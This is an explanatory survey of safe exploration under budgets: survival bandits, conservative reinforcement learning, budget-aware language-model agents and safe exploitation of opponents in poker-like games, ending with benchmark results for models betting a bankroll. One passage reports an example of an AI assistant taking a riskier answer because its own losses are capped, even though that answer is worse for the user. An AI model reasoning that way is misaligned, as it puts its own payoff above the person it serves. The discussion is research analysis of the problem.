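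### When every option can lose money

All these methods need a baseline that reliably adds to the surplus, which many agents lack. A trading agent, for example, may have only strategies that can each lose money and a seed allowance for trying them.

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study this case. The agent starts with a budget B, adds each payoff to it, and must stop when it runs out. One of their examples is a medical trial that an ethics committee will halt if the results get too bad. For an agent with a floor, B is the seed allowance, and "ruin" means losing all of it.

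If every option can lose, some risk of ruin is unavoidable, because any sequence of choices might begin with nothing but losses. Riou and colleagues also proved that no strategy is best for every set of options. They therefore looked for strategies that no other strategy can beat on one set of options without doing worse on another.

One group of such strategies divides the budget among the options. Each option gets its own share, keeps its own winnings, and is out of play once it has lost everything. The agent is ruined only if every option loses its share. Riou and colleagues tested the idea with a budget of 9, or 3 for each of these options:

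| Option | Loses 1 | Pays 0 | Wins 1 | Average payoff | Chance of eventually losing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 51% |
| B | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 40% | −0.20 | 100% |

The last column follows from the ruin formula, with the ratio of losses to wins in place of q/p. Multiplying the three chances gives a 6.4% risk of ruin. An agent that knew the odds could reduce the risk to 0.2% by putting the whole budget on B, so nearly all of the 6.4% comes from having to learn the odds. If it put everything on A, which has the highest average payoff, the risk would be 13%. An agent that knows the odds should therefore start with B and move to A once it has enough money to survive a bad run.

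Fixed shares make the agent give up on good options too easily. About half the time, the agent eventually loses A's three units and never tries A again, even if B has since made hundreds. Riou and colleagues solve this by starting again with larger shares whenever the agent's money passes certain thresholds. In one version, the first threshold is 810, and each option then gets a new share of 270. The agent explores more only after it has won enough to pay for the extra exploration, which adds almost nothing to the risk of ruin.

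Over 20,000 rounds, this version was ruined in 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.5% for fixed shares, 10% for ordinary UCB and 30% for Thompson sampling, another standard method. With only 200 runs of each, the difference between 4.5% and 5.5% could easily be chance, but Thompson sampling was clearly much riskier.

Another approach is to include the risk of ruin in the agent's goal. Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, subtract a penalty λ from the agent's score if it goes bankrupt. To value an option, the agent simulates many possible futures by drawing at random from the payoffs it has already seen. They tested this with eight options whose averages were all close to zero, starting from a budget of 0.5:

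| Method | Still in play after 500 rounds | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UCB | 20% | 0.81 |
| λ = 0 | 35% | 1.49 |
| λ = 10 | 70% | 1.72 |
| λ = 100 | 74% | 1.84 |
| λ = 1,000 | 75% | 1.74 |

Even with no penalty, the agent did better than UCB because its simulations accounted for ruin ending its earnings. A moderate penalty improved both survival and profit. Larger penalties helped slightly more agents survive but reduced the average final budget.

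An agent that takes its own possible ruin into account can also become reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant whose budget is a user's remaining goodwill, currently 10, with one answer left to give. A moderately detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 it has, so its own averages are 8 for the moderately detailed answer and 9 for the very detailed one. It therefore chooses the very detailed answer, which is worse for the user.

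The exposure rule removes this incentive if the account records losses in full. With a surplus of 10, the assistant is not allowed to risk losing 20 or 100. It would have to take its third option and ask the user for more detail, which gains 1 for certain.

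## Acting when each step changes what is possible next

A conservative bandit can always go back to its baseline and start saving again, because trying one supplier doesn't affect what the others offer. But many decisions change which choices are available later. If an agent skips a repair or lets its stock run out, its baseline may earn less the next day.

Computer scientists model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in some state, such as "machine running" or "machine broken". It chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. The baseline is now a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the rewards or probabilities and must learn a good policy by acting. A bandit problem is the special case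 with only one state.

### When the baseline stops working

Suppose an agent runs a machine that earns 1 a day, and the owner requires an average of at least 0.9. After 100 days the agent has earned 100 and needed 90, so it has a surplus of 10. It then tries a new setting that might earn nothing that day. In a bandit problem, where a trial doesn't affect later days, this would reduce the surplus by at most 0.9, so the agent could absorb eleven such trials. But if the setting breaks the machine for good, the surplus shrinks by 0.9 every day. It lasts 11 days, and from the 12th day on the agent's average stays below 0.9.

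The agent wrongly counted only one day's loss as its exposure. If the machine had 1,000 working days left, the experiment put 900 at risk, and the agent would have needed 9,000 days on the baseline to save that much.

Temporary damage can be fatal if it lasts too long. The surplus can cover a fault that stops the machine for eight days, which uses 7.2, but not a twelve-day fault, which needs 10.8. Permanent damage isn't always fatal. If the machine never fully recovers but still earns 0.95 a day, the surplus keeps growing.

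Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call a state unrecoverable if no future actions can prevent an eventual breach of the safety limit. The broken machine is in such a state from the first day, although its account stays above the floor for another eleven days. Their method allows an action only if the agent could then keep its future costs within the remaining budget. This test would let the machine risk an eight-day fault but not a twelve-day one. The method learns the costs from past records, which suits one of their test problems, steering ships through the crowded Singapore Strait. However, it uses expected costs, so an agent that must never breach its floor should use worst-case costs instead.

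Small daily risks of permanent damage add up just as small daily risks of breaching a floor do. If the machine has a 0.1% risk of breaking each day, the chance that it still works after 1,000 days is 37%. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a test for robots that nobody resets after a failure, points out that any risk that stays above a fixed level eventually leads to permanent failure. The agent can avoid this only if it stops experimenting or the risk shrinks fast enough. If the first experiment has a 1% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

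An agent may have no way to estimate such a risk. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent has no evidence about which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Most regret guarantees rely on the assumption that the agent can recover from any error. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state. By that measure, an agent that has picked the bad action is doing perfectly, because all its remaining choices are equally poor.

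Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Assuming the agent can apply what it has learned to similar situations, they prove that both its regret relative to the mentor and its number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps. But learning may be extremely slow. Their bound on total regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Halving the bound on average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about four million times as many if n is 10.

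### Exploring with a baseline that depends on the state

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) adapts the bandit constraint to settings where the agent can recover from damage. After every step, the agent's expected total reward must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned if it had run from the start.

The method compares the expected rewards of the policies the agent has chosen, so, like Conservative UCB, it doesn't guarantee what the agent actually earns. The researchers considered comparing actual earnings instead, but even the best possible policy would sometimes break that constraint through bad luck. Comparing long-run averages would be simpler, but a policy with a good long-run average can still earn very little at first.

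The CUCRL2 algorithm works in phases. At the start of each phase, the agent uses its data to find a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities. It picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these values, then estimates what that policy would earn under the least favourable ones. If this estimate, added to similarly cautious estimates for earlier phases, still meets the constraint, the agent runs the new policy for the whole phase. Otherwise it runs the baseline. A phase can be at most one step longer than the one before, so the agent knows the longest it might have to run the new policy.

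The estimates also have to allow for the state in which each phase begins. If a policy earns g per step in the long run, and its starting state can change the total by at most h, its expected earnings over t steps are between

tg − h and tg + h.

The agent assumes the lower figure for its own policies. Suppose a bad starting state could reduce the machine's output by a total of 5 before it settled down. The agent would have to deduct 5 for a phase, which is the surplus the baseline normally builds in 50 days. Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the surplus at once, because the baseline also has to start from whatever state the experiment left the machine in.

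The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent knows the baseline's long-run average and how much the starting state affects it, which is reasonable if the owner has used the baseline for years. Garcelon and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate these figures, though they call it very pessimistic. The second is that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows, so the guarantee doesn't cover a machine that can break permanently.

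Under these assumptions, CUCRL2's regret grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, as it does for the same algorithm without the constraint. The time spent on the baseline can also grow like √T, whereas in the bandit problem it stays nearly constant. If the task comes in episodes of fixed length that always restart from the same state, the number of episodes spent on the baseline grows only logarithmically.

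Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse that holds six items and faces random demand. The best ordering policy earned 0.603 per step on average, and the baseline earned 0.565. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 met the constraint at every value of α they tried. The unconstrained algorithm learned faster but often broke the constraint during the first 15,000 steps.

The constraint can also protect an owner from a badly designed learner. In *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, Azize and Gaizi (2021) gave the same warehouse problem to an algorithm that could learn only linear ordering rules. The best policy orders more only when stock falls to a certain level, which a linear rule can't express. Without the constraint, the algorithm did worse than the baseline and never improved, but with α at 10% it stayed close to the baseline.

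### Requiring every episode to be acceptable

When each episode affects a different person, the owner may want a limit on every episode, because treating earlier patients well doesn't justify treating the next one badly. In *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) give the agent a separate exploration budget for each episode and override choices that would exceed it. In tests based on treating sepsis and HIV, the agent learned while performing well against the baseline for every patient.

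*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected reward of every episode to be at least γ. If the baseline's expected reward is κ above γ, the agent can fall short of the baseline by at most κ in each episode, and it can't carry any unused part of that margin into later episodes.

The StepMix algorithm follows the baseline for the first part of an episode and an exploratory policy for the rest. It looks for the earliest point where it can switch and still keep a pessimistic estimate of the episode's reward above γ. In a ten-step episode, an agent that knows little might explore only in the last step, but once it has learned more, it might switch after step three. To use the full allowance, StepMix randomises between this switching point and the one just before it.

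A simpler version, EpsMix, chooses between the two policies at random before each episode starts. Suppose the baseline is worth 10, γ is 9, and the pessimistic estimate for the exploratory policy is 5. EpsMix can explore in 20% of episodes, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. That keeps the average at the required level, but one patient in five gets a treatment that may be worth only 5. An owner who chose this constraint to protect every patient should prefer StepMix, although it also protects only expected results, so a patient can still have a bad outcome.

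For both algorithms, the constraint adds regret that barely grows with the number of episodes. But when the allowance κ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the main added term in the regret bound, whereas it would double that term under a constraint on the running total. In simulations on small random problems, neither algorithm broke the constraint, while an unconstrained one broke it in early episodes.

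The allowance renews with each episode, like a monthly loss limit, so an owner who also cares about the total needs a second limit.

### Making the remaining budget part of the state

Sometimes the owner wants to limit something other than lost earnings, such as the time a car spends on the wrong side of the road. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of that quantity within a limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that this doesn't guarantee that any individual run is safe. The limit is also normally fixed before training, so changing it requires a new policy.

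*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) solves the second problem by making the budget an input to the policy. At each step, the policy chooses both an action and the budget to pass on to the next step. If the budget falls between the expected costs of two actions, the policy randomises between them. For example, with a budget of 0.2 and actions with expected costs of 0.1 and 0.5, it picks the higher-cost action a quarter of the time. The average cost is then 0.2, but whenever the policy picks the higher-cost action, the expected cost is more than twice the budget.

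In simulated driving, the budget was the share of time the car could spend in the oncoming lane while overtaking. One policy did almost as well as a set of policies trained separately for different trade-offs. But with a budget of zero, the car spent about 10% of its time in the oncoming lane because the neural network underestimated how long it would be there, so an owner can't treat the budget given to a learned policy as a hard limit.

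In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) aim for a limit that holds in every run. They add the remaining budget to the state, subtract each cost as it occurs, and penalise the agent heavily once the budget goes below zero. With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite score stays within budget with probability 1, but in practice the penalty has to be finite. Their policies stayed within budget in every test run on a simulated pendulum, but a few runs in a harder navigation task exceeded it.

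In a task with two linked pendulums, agents whose spending was limited only on average overspent from some starting positions and made up for it by underspending from others. When the researchers kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget, the agent became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. Training also has to cover a range of budgets, because an agent trained only with a budget of 60 sometimes overspent when it had 40 or 80, while one trained on random budgets from 5 to 100 handled both better.

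The method doesn't prevent overspending during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds can make overspending less common.

### Granted and earned budgets

These methods grant the agent a budget at the start, and every cost reduces it. A surplus is an earned budget, which can grow again after a loss. The owner can check a granted budget once, at the end, because if it is still positive then, it was positive all along. An agent with an earned budget can fall below its floor and later recover, so the owner has to check after every step.

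When little is left, an agent should also behave differently under the two kinds of budget. Suppose it has 10 to spend on market research. Today it can buy a report for 10 with a net gain of 12 for its owner. Tomorrow, the last day, there is a 50% chance of a report at the same price with a net gain of 30. If the 10 is all that remains of a granted budget, the agent should wait, because the chance of the better report is worth 15 on average. With 20 left, it should buy today's report, because it would still have enough for tomorrow's. If the 10 is surplus and the baseline will add another 10 overnight, the agent should buy today for the same reason.

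An agent that uses up a granted budget has to finish the task with free actions or give up, but one that uses up a surplus can return to the baseline and rebuild the surplus, as long as the baseline still works. Once the machine has broken, the surplus behaves like a granted budget that falls by 0.9 a day whatever the agent does.

### Teaching language models to work within a budget

A language-model agent has a granted budget when its owner limits the text it may generate, the tools it may call or the money it may spend. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes the simplest way to make an agent account for such a limit. A program called Budget Tracker adds the amounts used and remaining to the model's input before each step, with no extra training.

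To use this information well, the agent also needs to know how much of its budget the rest of the task will use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, to estimate this at each step of four kinds of task. Every model underestimated the amount more often than it overestimated it, on every kind of task. In runs that failed, the models still usually predicted success after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model judged success impossible cut the text generated in failed runs by 28% to 64%, and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

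In a simulated warehouse business, where the models also had to predict spending in dollars, the best model's range contained the true remaining cost only about half the time. An agent that has to set aside enough to finish a purchase or a repair can't rely on estimates like these.

Training helps agents work within a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models to complete everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. The models saw their total and remaining budgets at every step. Even with this information, before training the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19%.

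The researchers compared several ways of rewarding the models. One gave credit only for tasks completed within budget, and averaged 3.3 percentage points below the best method at each budget. Stopping every training run at the budget limit did worse, averaging 7.6 points below the best, probably because the models never saw the results of overspending. Letting an agent overspend to learn is acceptable in a simulation, but not with its owner's money.

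A harsher reward gave −1 for any overspending, so that failing within budget scored better than succeeding over it. An owner with a hard floor would rank the outcomes the same way. This reward generally produced the models most likely to stay within budget, but their rate of completing tasks within budget was on average 6 points below that of the best method.

The trained models also changed how they worked when steps were scarce. Under the better reward methods, the larger model made about 1.9 tool calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. A model trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step whatever its budget. The learned behavior carried over to budgets and apps not used in training, but no reward method kept every run within budget. Lamb and colleagues trained only with budgets that fall, so the training gave no incentive to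 learn when to go back to a baseline and rebuild a surplus.

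## Playing against an opponent

An agent that bets against an opponent needs a safe way to play that doesn't depend on predicting them. A slot machine's odds stay the same after a gambler works them out, but a poker player may notice that the agent has found a weakness and correct it, or may have faked the weakness from the start.

### What equilibrium play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors played for 1 unit a round, someone who always plays rock loses 1 unit every round to an opponent who catches on. Someone who chooses at random, giving each move a one-third chance, breaks even on average whatever the opponent does, and no strategy can guarantee a higher average. This guaranteed average is the value of the game, which is zero here. John von Neumann proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the highest average one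 player can guarantee equals the lowest average the other can hold them to. A strategy that guarantees the value is an equilibrium strategy.

The exploitability of a strategy is how far its average payoff can fall below the value when the opponent plays the best possible reply:

exploitability = value − worst-case average payoff.

In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1 per round, the most an opponent can win per round on average is 0 against a player who picks each move equally often at random, and 1 against a player who always plays rock. Against a player who picks rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, it is 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

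An essay on the Alignment Forum, *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, gives the usual reason for equilibrium play. If the opponent is rational and knows how the agent plays, the agent can't expect more than the value of the game, so it may as well secure that much. Many opponents don't meet those conditions. Against the player who favours rock, equilibrium play earns nothing on average, while always playing paper earns 250 over 1,000 rounds. But always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, so if the opponent was using rock as bait and switches to scissors, the agent loses 1 a round until it notices.

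The agent may also have misread an honest opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) treats deception and inaccurate models as separate dangers, and finds that most earlier methods handled only one of them. According to *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025), existing opponent-modeling methods can fail even against an opponent whose strategy never changes.

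The agent can use equilibrium play as its baseline, with a floor equal to the value of the game times the number of rounds. The obvious next step is to play the equilibrium until the agent is ahead and then gamble with the winnings.

### Luck and gifts

This turns out to be unsafe, and two rounds of rock-paper-scissors are enough to show it. The agent has won nothing yet, so it plays the first round at random. It wins, draws or loses with a probability of one-third each. After a draw or a loss, it plays at random again and breaks even on average. After a win, it has 1 to risk. Suppose the opponent has just shown rock, so the agent plays paper. An opponent who expects this plays scissors and takes the 1 back. The expected total is

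0 + ⅓ × (−1) = −⅓,

compared with zero for an agent that played at random both times.

The agent gives back its lucky wins but cannot recover its unlucky losses. An opponent who could predict its risky moves would win about 6 units from it on average over 100 rounds, and the expected loss grows with the number of rounds.

The opponent chooses the odds, and can make every bet that the agent places with its winnings a losing one. The exposure rule doesn't prevent this, since the agent risks only the unit that it won. The rule limits losses but doesn't check whether a bet is worth taking.

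Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, solved the problem by counting only the opponent's gifts. A gift is the amount an opponent's mistake is expected to lose, whatever happened in that round. Suppose the opponent has a fourth move, forfeit, which gives the agent 1 whatever the agent does. If the opponent forfeits, the agent gains 1 that did not come from luck. It can now risk 1 on its guess that the opponent favours rock. Even if the forfeit was bait, the opponent can win back only the 1 it gave up.

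The same researchers had earlier conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but their method disproved this.

It works with an account k, which starts at zero. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. Among all strategies with an exploitability of at most k, it plays the one that does best against its model of the opponent.
2. It sees the opponent's move and calculates what its own strategy earns on average against that move. This removes the luck in its own random choice.
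3. It subtracts the value of the game and adds the result to k.

In the example, the forfeit raises k from 0 to 1, and the agent plays paper. If the opponent plays rock, k rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, k falls to 0 and the agent returns to random play. With k at 0.2, the agent could play paper in a fifth of rounds and choose at random in the rest, a strategy with an exploitability of exactly 0.2.

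The account can't go below zero, because the agent never plays a strategy that could lose more than k on average. The account also equals the agent's total expected payoff minus the value of all the rounds played. So the total expected payoff is never below that value, which is what equilibrium play guarantees, however clever the opponent is and however bad the agent's model. A poor model can still waste gifts.

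Ganzfried and Sandholm also devised versions that wait longer before exploiting the opponent. One plays an equilibrium until the account covers the full exploitability of the best reply to its model of the opponent. Another waits until the account covers that amount for every remaining round. With 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors left, the first plays paper every time only once k reaches 1, and the second only once k reaches 20.

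An agent that always risks its whole account can lose everything even when each round is in its favour, like any all-in bettor. Suppose it has a k of 1 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors and faces the player who picks rock half the time. If it plays paper as often as k allows, the ruin formula gives it a 50% chance of eventually losing the whole account. Kelly's method would have it risk a third of k at a time, so the account would shrink after losses but never reach zero.

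### When an opponent gives anything away

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Every move breaks even against random play, so an opponent who plays rock a thousand times in a row makes no mistake that counts toward the agent's k. Because k stays at zero, the agent never exploits the pattern, even though the opponent's moves are easy to predict.

Gifts exist only when the agent has an equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best reply. Poker has many of them. In Kuhn poker, a tiny version used for research, each player puts in 1 chip and receives one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. A player may then bet one more chip, and the other must match the bet or fold. Folding a king is always a mistake, because the king can't lose.

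Suppose the agent acts first and follows an equilibrium in which it bets a third of its jacks as a bluff and never bets a queen. It then bets into an opponent's king in 1 hand out of 18. An opponent who folds the king loses 1 chip instead of winning 2 by calling. This 3-chip difference averages a sixth of a chip per hand, so k rises by that amount when the agent sees such a fold. The agent assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly with any other card.

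This calculation requires the agent to see the opponent's card afterwards, and poker players don't normally show a hand they have folded. An agent that can't see the card has to assume the opponent held whichever card makes the fold least of a mistake. Here that card is a jack, so the agent records no gift.

Even with an accurate account, the guarantee covers only averages. An agent that plays rock-paper-scissors at random for 100 rounds will finish more than 8 units behind about 15% of the time, through bad luck alone. An owner who needs a hard limit on losses should have the agent track its surplus in money separately from its gift account, since a lucky streak raises only the surplus. The agent should use the surplus to decide whether it can afford another round, and the gift account to decide how far it may depart from equilibrium play in that round.

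### Phased aggression

An owner who accepts a small expected loss can give the gift account a seed allowance. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* describes an earlier method by McCracken and Bowling, which topped up the agent's allowance in round t by an amount such as 1/t. These top-ups add up to about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds. The average per round shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit, so the method is safe only in an endless game.

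The method in *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) needs only a fixed allowance. It extends phased aggression, which Even-Dar and colleagues devised for agents that see what every possible move would have earned. The extension works for agents that see only the result of the move they made.

The agent follows the equilibrium with probability 1 − α and a standard learning algorithm, which gradually shifts towards whatever has worked, with probability α. Let R be the most that the learner can be expected to fall behind the best fixed strategy. The agent begins with α = 1/R, so it can expect to lose at most R × 1/R = 1 by using the learner.

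The agent also keeps an estimate of how much the best fixed strategy would have beaten the equilibrium by. When the estimate passes 2R, the learner, which trails that strategy by at most R, must itself have beaten the equilibrium by at least R. Since the agent used it for a share 1/R of its play, it has gained at least 1. It then doubles α and starts a new phase, with the learner reset:

| Phase | α | Most the agent can lose in the phase | Least it has gained when the phase ends |
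|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/R | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/R | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/R | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8/R | 8 | 8 |

An agent in phase 4 has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and can lose up to 8, so its overall expected loss is at most 1. If α reaches 1, the agent drops the equilibrium and uses only the learner. These gains and losses are expected values, which the agent estimates from the moves it tried.

Against any opponent, the agent's expected loss over the whole game is at most the difference between the best and worst results of a single round. In rock-paper-scissors played for $1 a round, that is $2. If the opponent doesn't react to the agent and some fixed strategy could beat their play by a steady margin, the agent's expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An ordinary learning algorithm wins at the same long-run rate but risks a loss that grows with the square root of the number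 of rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rules have no comparable guarantee on winnings.

The doubling takes a long time to become useful. With the settings in the proof, R is about 445 for 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who always plays rock, each phase lasts about 1,800 rounds, so the agent is still following the equilibrium 93% of the time by the end. In a game of a million rounds, it would rely fully on the learner after about 230,000.

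The method also requires the safe strategy to play every move with at least some probability δ. The agent learns about moves in the equilibrium at no extra risk. But trying a move that the equilibrium never includes is always a departure from safe play, so the agent faces the same impossibility result as a bandit algorithm that must perform within a constant amount of a single fixed option.

When an equilibrium leaves out some moves, the agent can ignore them and learn only among the rest. It stays just as safe, but it can't exploit weaknesses that require an excluded move.

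A small δ makes learning slower. Müller and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret of order √T/δ over T rounds. They also proved that any algorithm with a constant expected loss must have worst-case regret of at least order √(T/δ). When δ is 1%, dividing by δ multiplies the upper bound by 100 and the lower bound by 10. A better algorithm may therefore exist, but any algorithm with a constant expected loss must have higher worst-case regret when the safe strategy rarely tries some action.

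Müller and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, over 1,000 rounds with five repeats. Neither the method nor equilibrium play lost money to the other methods, and both won a significant amount from an ordinary learning algorithm. They then tried opponents with specific faults. Against one who always bet with a jack, equilibrium play won nothing, so that fault produces no gifts. The new method also won almost nothing at first, but then its winnings rose sharply as it exploited the opponent almost as well as possible. The ordinary learner lost money while it explored, but eventually won at the same rate. The new method's winnings rose much sooner than the settings in the proof would suggest, which is encouraging, though three scripted opponents in a three-card game are a modest test.

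### Games too large to solve

Real poker is too large for anyone to calculate an exact equilibrium. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points. Programs instead solve a simplified version and translate the solution back to the full game, but a perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategy by some small amount. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method can't start from such a strategy, because k, the amount the agent may risk, starts at zero, and at zero the agent may play only strategies that no opponent can exploit.

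*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* replaces the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's actual strategy. Suppose the game's value is zero and the agent's approximate strategy could lose up to 0.05 chips a hand. The agent then has to average at least −0.05 chips a hand, and anything it earns above that counts as a gift.

This is the same as lowering the floor. Over 1,000 hands, the agent may lose 50 chips on average and still meet its guarantee. It also builds up an account against opponents whose only mistake is failing to find the agent's flaws. That is reasonable if the flaws are hard to find, but less so if the opponent is holding back to let the account grow before attacking.

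### Agents that check a strategy before playing it

An agent can also calculate the worst case of each new strategy directly before using it, as the agent in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) does. That agent counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 types of situation. It treats a habit as a weakness only if the habit differs from equilibrium play by more than 10 percentage points after allowing for the statistical margin of error, and it then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data. The chance of any false alarm during a match is at most 5%.

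The agent next works out a reply to an opponent who follows this model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. Raising p makes the reply more aggressive. Before using the reply, the agent calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and discards the reply if that amount exceeds a budget set by the owner. So an error in the model can reduce the agent's profit but can't push its expected loss over the budget.

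Li and Huang tested the agent mainly on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, against 24 scripted opponents. Against one opponent, a cautious reply with p set at 0.5 earned 46% of the maximum gain with only 6% of the exploitability of the most aggressive reply. Overall, the agent's steady gain was 6.2 times that of a method that waits for proof of profit and then exploits fully. That method never acted against the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many situations.

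The final check made the agent much safer. A comparison agent used the same model and the same p, but mixed equilibrium play with the full best reply and skipped the check. Its strategy could lose 2.04 chips a hand, 13.6 times the budget. The checked agent stayed within budget in all 36,000 audited hands across three games. In the largest game, it often had too little data to confirm a weakness in a short match, so it stayed safe but earned less.

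Other researchers train neural networks to spot and exploit weak play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), for example, uses scripted training opponents, including one that never bets or calls. Li and Huang object that such an agent's potential losses depend on whether its learned model of the opponent is correct.

However, their own budget renews with every hand, much as a monthly loss limit renews every month, so it doesn't limit the agent to gambling with winnings. At 0.15 chips a hand, an agent could lose 120 chips on average over an 800-hand match. An owner could fix this by using Ganzfried and Sandholm's account k as the budget, since the check measures exactly the quantity k is meant to cover. The calculation has to go through the whole game, so for now this works only in small games.

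### Several players, or shared interests

All these guarantees require a single opponent whose losses are the agent's gains. With three players, an equilibrium strategy may not protect the player using it from losses. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If everyone flips a fair coin, each player breaks even on average, and this is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. But if the other two always choose heads, an agent that keeps flipping its coin differs from them half the time and pays 2 when it does, so it loses an average of 1 per round.

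The other two players don't have to be conspiring. Everyone choosing heads is also an equilibrium, so all three players could be using strategies from different equilibria.

The agent could still measure its winnings against its own worst case, as *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* suggests for games with several players. In the coin game, the floor would then fall by 1 every round. If the others flip fairly, the agent only breaks even, but its gift account grows by 1 a round. After 100 rounds, it could gamble away 100 units without breaking its guarantee.

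When the players' interests partly coincide, an opponent's mistake may not be a gift. A rival shop that accidentally sets its prices too low loses money, but it also takes the agent's customers. An agent that counted the rival's losses as its own winnings would be gambling with money it never received.

Some methods for these games let the designer choose how much to trust the other players. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini have the agent weigh its confidence in a prediction against a safety margin, which sets how much worst-case performance it may give up. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2023) assumes that each opponent acts rationally with a chosen probability and might do anything the rest of the time. Such a solution always exists, but computer scientists doubt that there is a fast general method for calculating one. The protection also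 depends on the chosen probability, so it is weaker than a guarantee that holds against every opponent.

An agent that is buying or selling often has a simpler safe option: refusing the deal. If refusing costs nothing, the agent can guarantee itself at least zero, however many other parties there are and whatever they want, and it can measure its gains from zero. It loses that protection once it signs a contract that lets someone else's decisions cost it money.

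## How language-model agents handle a bankroll

The methods so far assume that an agent calculates the right stake and then bets it. Language models can state and explain Kelly's formula, but in tests with a bankroll they often bet a different amount from the one it gives.

### A season of football betting

In *KellyBench*, a test that the company General Reasoning released in April 2026, a model manages a bankroll through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. On each of 120 matchdays, it sees the fixtures and a bookmaker's odds. It can bet on the result of each match or on whether the teams will score more than 2.5 goals between them. It also has decades of match records and a computer on which to build forecasts. Five models each played the season five times, and all of them lost money on average:

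| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The runs used models from early 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came later and may forecast better.

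It is hard to make a profit in the test because the odds include a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor who forecasts no better than the bookmaker loses about 5p of every pound staked. The model must also place at least one bet on every matchday, but a bet can be as small as a penny. The models started with £220, which the published results scale up to £100,000. A model that bet only a penny on each matchday could have lost at most £1.20, or about 0.5% of its starting money, which is better than any model's average result.

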